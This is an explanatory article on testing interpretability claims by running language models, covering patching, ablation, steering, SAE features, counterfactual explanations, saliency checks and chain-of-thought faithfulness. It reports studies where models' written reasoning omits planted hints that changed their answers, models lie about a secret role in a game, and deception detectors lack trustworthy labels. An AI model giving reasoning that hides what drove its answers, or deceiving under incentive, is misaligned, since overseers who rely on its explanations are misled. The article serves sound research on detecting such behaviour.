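# Which interpretability claims can be checked by running the model itself

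## What interpretability methods claim and how a run can contradict them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training on data. Nobody writes down what each weight is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They may claim that a small change to the input would flip the answer, that one component performs one step of a task, or that some pattern of internal numbers stands for honesty. Some claims predict what the network will do when someone runs it, so a run can show them to be wrong. Others are about what an internal state means or why it is there, and it is much less clear what could count against them.

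### What happens in a run

Most current interpretability work is on language models. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A run, or forward pass, is one execution of this calculation.

The run begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

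vector after layer = vector before layer + attention output + MLP output

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the vector at any depth is therefore the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This lets an experimenter remove one contribution and leave the others in place. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To produce a longer text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

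The weights stay fixed throughout, so the same input gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors, and anyone with the weights can repeat the run. An experimenter can also overwrite any intermediate number, such as an activation, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. This is called an intervention.

### Features, probes, circuits and the ways of testing them

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as a unit of meaning. Its strength on a given input is how far the activation extends along that direction. Researchers look for directions because individual neurons, the single numbers in an activation, often respond to several unrelated things.

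A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training produces these features as unlabeled directions. A person or another language model then gives a feature a label, such as "deception", after looking at the texts on which it is strongest. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations but, as Barez and colleagues stress, does not show that later layers use it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task.

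Three interventions put such descriptions to the test. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation recorded in another. Suppose a researcher records a run on "The capital of France is" and patches one activation into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Rome to Paris, the patch has carried the country across. The size of the effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

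where M is some number read off the output, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input. Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation, at a chosen strength, to push the model's behaviour one way.

### The demand for claims that can fail

The demand that interpretability claims be open to refutation goes back to Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They adopted Karl Popper's principle that a statement about reality must be falsifiable, and argued that their field relied too much on untested pictures and intuitions. One of their examples was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In experiments they reviewed, many saliency methods produced nearly the same map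 after all of the classifier's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which contains no information about any classifier. Their other example was the single neuron with an appealing meaning. One team had reported a "sentiment neuron", but when another team ablated it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed.

Leavitt and Morcos rewrote one hypothesis in steps until it could fail in an informative way. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function", is untestable because nobody can say what would make it false. The second, "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons", could fail, but finding some is only weak evidence that selectivity matters. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons lowers test accuracy. The best version predicts that ablating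 curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, and contrasts this with a rival prediction that removing a curve direction spread over many neurons lowers accuracy more.

The idea has since entered definitions of the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts only falsifiable explanations as mechanistic interpretability. The idea's current form comes from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which sets three standards for claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism again across runs and under small disturbances. It should also be predictive, stating beforehand what will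 happen under conditions not yet examined.

Their example shows why the first standard is not enough. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. Suppose that one neuron drives this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" then fit every example equally well, but only the first amounts to bias. Separating them requires an input from outside that data, such as a man who is not a doctor. Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their standards and find none that meets all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, probing passes only on reproducibility, and explanations from attention patterns fail all three. These grades are judgements, but they fit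 the complaints Leavitt and Morcos made six years earlier.

### What a checkable claim has to contain

A claim can be checked by running the model if it predicts the result of a specified run, so that a different result would count against it. Whoever makes the claim has to name the inputs, any internal edit, the quantity to measure, and the result that would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives "this head is an induction head" (an attention head that continues repeated sequences) as an example of a meaningful claim that nobody can strictly verify as worded. The paper's remedy is to set a numerical threshold before the analysis. A claim that misses the threshold has failed, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one.

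Choosing a pass criterion often requires a comparison, as an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that included a planted hint naming a wrong option, then explained their answers. The hint raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation drew on the hint. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the hint's identity almost perfectly (a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Editing along it shifted the output more than editing along a random direction of matching geometry. But the same fitting procedure, applied to scrambled hint labels, gave a direction that reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The claim would have passed if the criterion had been that the edit has an effect,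 or even that it has more effect than a random direction.

### One vague claim, three predictions

A researcher might find a direction in a middle layer of a model and claim that it is "the honesty feature". A run of the model could contradict predictions that this claim suggests, but not the claim as stated.

The simplest prediction is that the direction separates true statements from false ones on new subjects. To test this, one can feed the model 500 true and 500 false statements on subjects not used to find the direction and, without editing anything, measure how far the activation at the last token extends along it. The prediction fails if a random true statement scores above a random false one less than, say, 80 per cent of the time. Passing would still establish less than the label "truth direction" suggests. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues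 (2026) tested probes on five types of truth, from definitional to ethical, and on several kinds of lying. They found truth directions ranging from general ones to ones confined to a single domain, so a direction could do well on geography and badly on flattery.

Steering can test whether adding an honesty direction to a model's activations makes its answers more honest. The test adds the direction at a fixed strength while the model answers prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The prediction fails if the share of honest answers rises no more than it does with a random direction of the same length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar test. Honesty steering raised the honest share in Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending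 on the method, with smaller gains on scenarios such as questions about statistics.

The last prediction concerns ablation. To test it, we take pressured questions that the unedited model answers honestly, remove each activation's component along the direction, and count the answers that stay honest. If nearly all do, the model does not need the direction to answer those questions honestly.

Vague labels sometimes fail such tests. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed models in a game where a secret role made lying the winning move. They adjusted more than a hundred SAE features with labels related to deception, and Llama 3.3 70B still gave a false role. Adjusting a feature labelled "bananas" did keep bananas out of the text, as its label suggested. The study is small and preliminary, and it does not settle whether the deception labels were wrong or the SAE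 had missed the mechanism.

Passing one of the three tests does not guarantee passing another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three claims about sentiment: that a feature predicts it, that the feature can steer it, and that the model itself uses the feature to decide it.

Even if the direction passes all three, calling it "the honesty feature" claims more than those results show. "The" implies that there is only one such feature, but Barez and colleagues note that a direction can steer models towards or away from refusing requests without being the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. "Honesty" implies that the feature is not something related, such as caution or a factual tone, which may coincide with honesty on every prompt tested. The label also suggests that the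 direction plays the same role in cases nobody has tested. Testing further predictions can support more of what the label claims, but a general word like "honesty" will always cover more cases than any list of runs.

### Four grades of claim

How much of a claim a run can reach varies, and four grades cover the range.

| Grade | What running the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain run | A run without internal edits settles the claim | "Deleting 'not' from this review changes the model's rating" |
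| Edited run | A run with an internal edit settles the claim for the inputs and edits tested | "Setting this attention head to its average output halves accuracy on these 200 sentences" |
| Partly refutable | A run can refute only part of the claim | "This is the honesty feature" |
| No known run | No run that anyone has described bears on the claim | "The model has this feature because training rewarded honest answers" |

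A model may have two routes to the same answer, so ablating one can change nothing even though the model normally uses it. An edit can also push activations into states that no ordinary input produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat "necessary" and "sufficient" as relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

The lowest grade is provisional, and a claim in it may still be testable by other means. Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn neurons that specialise in one class of image, because it acts on a network that has already learned them. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks under a penalty on such specialisation and found the specialisation largely unnecessary. That is good evidence about why a property is there, or whether it needs to be, but it comes from training other networks.

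Researchers have also ranked claims by how much they assert. Pearl's ladder of causation goes from association to intervention to counterfactuals, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has six levels, from "some decoder can read this feature" to an account that predicts cases it was not fitted to. A claim ranked high on such a scale can still be easy to refute, provided its author has specified which runs would test it.

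### Why refuting is easier than confirming

A single run in which the model does X refutes the claim "no input makes the model do X", but runs cannot confirm the claim because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens alone. Random sampling can only bound how often the model does X. If 10,000 prompts drawn independently from some source never produce X, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts from that source would. This bound is of little use against someone searching for a prompt that produces X, because they do not choose prompts at random.

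One run can confirm the claim "some input makes the model do X", but no run can refute it. This is why Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm only the presence of a capability, and they see verifying its absence as a reason to look inside the model. Looking inside does not remove the difficulty by itself, because "nothing in this model computes X" is also a claim about every input, and edited runs test only a sample of them. Running every input on a fixed list can confirm or refute a claim about that list. For example, running all 200 sentences settles whether "accuracy on these 200 sentences halves" is true, but the claim covers only those sentences.

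Eftekharizadeh reads a failed intervention as "not established" for that particular edit, site, strength and measure, since the model might use the same information through an untested route. The run refutes the specific prediction, but the broader claim can still be defended by proposing another layer or direction, and vaguer claims are easier to defend this way.

### Labels that a run does not supply

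Running a model produces text and numbers, but these don't show whether the text was deceptive. Testing the claim "this probe detects deceptive answers" therefore requires answers that someone has already labelled deceptive or honest, confidently and on independent grounds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an answer strategically deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

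A model's false statement may not be a lie. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. A prompt telling Gemini that it is Qwen, another company's model, seems to change what Gemini takes to be true. If so, its false statements about itself are not lies.

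The same problem affects the steering result above. Its percentages count the answers that MASK labels honest, so they are strong evidence that steering changed the model's MASK scores but weaker evidence that it made the model more honest. One way to avoid this is to define the label by behaviour alone. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) does this for AI agents. It found that activations recorded before a decision predicted deceptive behaviour afterwards, and it describes these signals as predictors of behaviour rather than direct evidence of deceptive intent. This makes the claim testable but leaves out intent, which is what Smith and colleagues most want a detector for.

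A deception probe can classify every run as deceptive or not, even when nobody can check whether it is right. We don't need outside labels to check a claim that deleting one word flips the model's answer, because we can compare the model's answers with and without that word.

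## Claims about what a changed input would do

Anyone who can run a model on two inputs can test whether deleting one word flips its answer, including customers who reach the model only through a company's servers and have no access to its weights or activations. Explanations based on changed inputs come from research on automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using "counterfactual explanations" to tell people why a computer had turned them down without describing how it works inside. Such an explanation identifies the input values behind a decision and describes how the decision would have differed if only those values had changed.

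Ideally the change is the smallest one that works. If f is the model, x the original input and d a measure of distance between inputs, the explanation is the changed input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

### The flip, the smallest change and the reason

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone with an income of 38,000, and the explanation is that 42,000 would have been enough. To test this, we run the model again with the income changed to 42,000. If the model approves the loan, the explanation is right that the higher income would have changed the decision; otherwise, it is false.

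Most applicants would also take the explanation to mean that the approval threshold is about 42,000. If the model also approves the application at 40,000, this reading is wrong. Confirming that 42,000 is the lowest sufficient income would take 3,999 runs, one for each whole number from 38,001 to 41,999, unless we can assume that a higher income never turns an approval into a denial, which nothing in a neural network's training guarantees.

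A claim that a change is the smallest possible also has no definite test until someone specifies how to measure distance, because different measures can give different answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a slightly above-average result. With plain squared distance, the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to average was to cut the grade average to 1.5 and leave the exam score almost the same, at 38.4. When each quantity was scaled by its spread in the data, the smallest change was to a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

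The smallest input change that flips a model's output can be useless as an explanation. Finding it is the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives it a new label. Wachter and colleagues warn that whether the changed input could really occur matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

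The explanation also suggests that income was the model's reason for refusing, which is harder to test. Suppose the model approves this applicant at incomes of 40,000 and above and refuses below that. It may apply a fixed threshold of 40,000, or it may require an income at least four times the 10,000 loan the applicant wants. Runs that vary only the income can't distinguish these rules. A run with an income of 38,000 and a loan of 9,000 can, because the ratio rule would approve the applicant and the fixed threshold would not.

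Features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still matter. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. Running the model on more inputs can reveal such dependencies and rule out competing accounts of the rule it follows. But two models can give the same answer to every input and still calculate it differently, so changing the input can't distinguish them. If "the model's reason" means a step in its calculation, the test has to involve the model's internals.

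### Counterfactuals that language models write themselves

A language model can answer a question and then write a counterfactual, a version of the input meant to change its answer. Running the new input in a fresh conversation shows whether the answer changes. It is much harder to check whether the edit is the smallest one that changes the answer, because nobody can run every possible text.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) described people and houses by only two to four features, so that they could run each model on every combination of values. In the income task, for example, the model had to predict from a person's age and level of education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible inputs. The researchers could then look up the nearest input that flipped the model's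 answer and compare it with the one the model had proposed.

When the prompt only asked for a counterfactual, the seven models tested nearly always proposed a change that worked. On the income task, the change flipped the answer 97 per cent of the time on average. But the changes were far too large. Asked to turn a house into one it would price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. o3 was right that it would price such a house above $1.5 million, but its answer gives almost no information about the smallest change that would have been enough.

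When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the flip rate on the income task fell to 36 per cent because the models changed the input too little. Across all tasks, they found that smallest change 15 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether the models failed because their answers shift with the wording of the question, leaving no stable boundary between answers to find, or because they cannot work out distances. The results counted against both explanations. When the income task was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, and o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all of 1,000 trials. A better clue was that a DeepSeek model never tried, in 30 reasoning traces, to predict its own answer to the changed input. But instructing it to do so raised its flip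 rate on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Large models do better on ordinary text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models to change their own verdicts on film reviews and short logical inference problems by making minimal edits. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama succeeded on 3 per cent of the reviews, while the two largest Qwen models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on both tasks. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Editing text may be an easier task, since swapping "dull" for "engaging" more reliably changes a verdict than adding two years to someone's age. The study measured how close each rewrite stayed to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

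In some of the paper's runs, the model first listed the words behind its verdict and then changed only those. These edits usually matched the words that human annotators had marked as evidence more closely than its edits in the other runs did, but they did not reliably flip more verdicts. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 43 to 60 per cent, while the flip rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent. So an explanation can resemble a human's reasons more closely while being a less accurate guide to the model's behaviour.

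### Reasons given in words

Models also explain their answers in free text, either afterwards or in a chain of thought written before answering. These explanations seldom mention a changed input, but they often imply what one would do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's fame. If fame were the main reason, the order of the list should hardly matter, but moving the show to the end reduced its selection to 4 of 30 responses.

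Editing the input can also improve an explanation. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The error was also uncommon when only one of the original names remained, so the two names together seem to have caused it. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that runs such investigations for about $1 to $2 each, and present the results as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. Researchers use similar edits to test for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

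Running a model on two related questions can sometimes discredit its stated reason for an answer, even when the true reason is unknown. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to logically opposed questions. A model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give a plausible argument each time.

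### Planted hints

Planting a hint, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, lets experimenters test a model's stated reasoning against a known cause. They ask the same question with and without the hint. If the answer changes to the wrong option that the hint names, the hint presumably caused the change, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023, when they found that biased prompts changed models' answers but the reasoning did not mention the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

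*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint, from 36 per cent for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier to 54 per cent for a professor's opinion and 79 per cent for an answer key obtained without authorisation.

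DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent here, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. The standard alone can make a large difference to the result. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The overall rate was 74 per cent with a keyword search, 83 per cent with keywords plus a panel of models, and 70 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. For the professor hint, Young's figures are 97 per cent with keywords and the panel, and 54 per cent with Claude. The keyword rules accept any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Running the model can show that a hint changed its answer, but someone still has to judge whether the text acknowledges the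 hint.

### What an omission refutes and what a mention leaves open

When a hint changes the answer and the reasoning omits the hint, comparing the two runs refutes the claim that the reasoning includes everything that decided the answer. The steps it does include may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. In cases that failed the hint test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had influenced some of the answers.

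They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint came from a professor, the small model gemma-3-4b had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 samples. It never mentioned hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, however many samples they drew. The professor result supports their view that some omissions are a matter of selection. It is of little help to someone monitoring a model in use, who usually has only one trace to read.

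A mention of a hint is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may cite a hint that made no difference to its answer. Detecting this requires cases where the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Karvonen and colleagues included such cases when they tested Qwen3-8B after training it to explain its own behaviour. When users had stated their opinion in the prompt, the trained model attributed its answer to that opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82 per cent of the cases where it had not. Before training, both figures were 1 per cent. The model had learned to cite the hint but not to tell when it mattered. A test like Young's, which examines only changed answers, would have recorded a large improvement. A much larger Qwen model did better after the same kind of training, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the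 cases where it had changed the answer and 31 per cent of the cases where it had not.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built both kinds of case into training. They rewarded reasoning from which a second model could predict the answer without the hint. The reasoning therefore had to admit the hint's influence when there was some, and not invent it when there was none. Their score combines the two:

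score = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

A model scores zero if its reasoning always cites the hint as the cause of its answer, or never does. Training raised the score for hints by about 35 points, including for kinds of hint left out of training. It did not help with hints against an option rather than for one. When Hase and Potts trained on more general changes to the question, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points.

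### Explanations as aids to prediction

Hint tests depend on models falling for hints, which stronger models may stop doing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The observer, another language model, makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

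gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent counts as a gain of 25 per cent, because it removes a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease and income, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

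Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the men and women.

The average gain does not appear in every setting. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models' explanations of odd behaviour on open-ended prompts did not help observers. They suggest that the kind of task explains the difference. The questions in the positive study describe each case by a short list of features, so an explanation that names the right feature helps a lot. A long conversation has many more candidate causes, and an explanation may name one unrelated to the change being predicted.

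### Saliency maps and random weights

The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much a classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Each value is a claim about a changed input, and running the classifier on the altered image tests it. But people usually read a bright patch as the part of the image that the classifier relied on. Covering the patch is only a rough test of that, since an image with a grey square in it is unusual.

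Adebayo and colleagues introduced the random-weights test that Leavitt and Morcos cited in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised a trained classifier one layer after another, from the output back towards the image, and compared the maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the classifier has learned should change as randomisation removes that learning. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network, did change. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it traces the score back to the image, gave nearly the same map with the upper layers randomised. This refutes the claim that its maps show what those layers learned. Researchers have since run SAEs on random networks as a similar check.

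Some replies dispute how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In 2018, Sundararajan and Taly argued that an early version of the work ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the label. For integrated gradients, a method they had helped develop, they said it also included pixels whose value is zero by construction. After correcting both points, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task confounds the test, because quite different models may produce similar maps if the object is the only prominent thing in the image.

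Binder and colleagues added in 2023 that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Strong signals from those layers still tend to dominate the output, so even a good map should change only to a limited extent. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass the check easily, because any two samples of noise look different.

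## Claims tested by patching, ablation and steering

Changing a model's inputs cannot establish how it computes its answer, so testing claims about the computation requires overwriting activations during a run. This shows what a particular edit does, but it is weaker evidence about how the unedited model works. An edit can produce the expected answer through a computation the model never performs on its own, and removing something the model relies on can leave the answer unchanged.

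### A patch step by step

To explain activation patching, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose a researcher suspects that one MLP layer supplies the city. Testing this takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher stores the layer's activation.
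2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt without any edit.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the layer's activation with the stored one.

The metric is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Researchers call these scores logits, and a logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as probable as "Rome", and −1.0 in the corrupted run, which makes "Rome" 2.7 times as probable as "Paris". If the patched run gives 2.2, then

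share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 80 per cent

A patch can restore part of the gap without changing the answer. For example, a patched value of −0.2 would restore 20 per cent of the gap and still leave "Rome" ahead. Researchers therefore often also report the share of patches that flip the answer.

### Restoring a component and removing it

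The patch above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, so it tests the claim that this activation is sufficient to bring "Paris" back. A result near −1.0 would refute that claim. The reverse patch puts the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run, so it tests the claim that the layer's normal activation is necessary for the model to answer "Paris". A result near 3.0 would refute that claim.

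A component can pass one test and fail the other. If the reverse patch lowers the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.6, a tenth of the gap, the layer is largely sufficient but hardly necessary. This would happen if another component also supplied the city. When the answer needs two components at once, each is necessary but not sufficient. Removing either one loses the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

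"Sufficient" also means less here than in ordinary speech. Both prompts ask where a landmark is, so the corrupted run already contains the question and lacks only the right landmark. The patch shows that the activation is enough when the rest of the question is already there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a similar limit on what refusal experiments can show. If editing an activation makes a model refuse, that supports the claim that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attempts to get around it.

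### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Removing a component means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement can change the result. For example, a component might output 6 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 4 when it is plural. If later layers compute the logit difference between "is" and "are" as 3 × (output − 5), the unedited model favors the correct verb in both cases.

| What replaces the output | Value | Singular subject | Plural subject |
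|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 6 or 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| The average | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The value from a singular prompt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The value from a plural prompt | 4 | −3 | −3 |

Zero ablation makes the component's effect look very large, and even raises the model's confidence on plural subjects. Most of this comes from removing a constant 5 that the later layers depend on. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the information about grammatical number. However, it substitutes a value that no prompt produces, which is harmless in this example but might not be in a network that responds less linearly.

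Resampled ablation replaces a component's value with one from another input. That value is natural on its own, but it can insert false information as well as remove true information, and its effect depends on which inputs the researcher draws from. Optimal ablation uses the replacement that distorts the model least; *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) mentions it in its review of earlier work. A prediction such as "ablating this component halves accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

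### Editing one SAE feature

An SAE allows finer edits. It rebuilds an activation h from the feature strengths z as b + Dz, where b is a constant and the columns of D are the feature directions. The rebuilt activation is never exact and leaves an error e = h − (b + Dz).

The obvious way to edit a feature is to change z to z′ and put b + Dz′ into the run, but this also discards e. Suppose that along some direction h has the value 10, the SAE rebuilds 9, and the feature contributes 2 of the 9. Setting the feature to zero then gives 7. The activation has changed by 3, and a third of the change has nothing to do with the feature. Adding the remainder back solves this:

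h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The edited value is 8. If z′ equals z, the formula returns h exactly, so an edit that changes no feature leaves the run unchanged.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this edit can still create a state the model would never reach on its own, for instance by making a feature very strong or combining features that do not occur together. The formula also does not guarantee that the edit removes the whole concept. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so ablating one of them understates how much the model relies on the concept. It may also fold a general property into a more specific feature, so ablating that feature removes more than its label suggests. The edit also leaves e unchanged, and e contains whatever the SAE failed to capture.

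### A patch that works by the wrong route

Researchers can also patch along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

new state = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v) v

The patched run has A's value along v and B's values along every perpendicular direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training v until patches along it produce the answers the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

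Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can mislead. It takes a number x, computes the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. The network also copies the input to h₁, which has no effect on the output. A change in h₂ would move the output twice as much as the same change in h₃, but h₂ is zero for every input.

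The input 1 gives the state A = (1, 0, 1), and the input −1 gives the state B = (−1, 0, −1). Patching B along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds the part of A − B = (2, 0, 2) that lies along this direction, which is (1, 1, 0). The patched state is (0, 1, −1), and its output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. This equals A's output, although h₃ still has B's value. The difference in h₁ determined the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output by changing h₂.

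When each component is patched separately, only the h₃ patch changes the output. Patching h₁ alone gives (1, 0, −1) and leaves the output at −1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because h₂ is zero in both states. Patching h₃ alone gives (−1, 0, 1) and changes the output to 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands something to, so the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had traced information about the order of the names through certain attention heads and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP, and patching along it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction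 fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the MLP's entire activation increased the difference by 8 per cent. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

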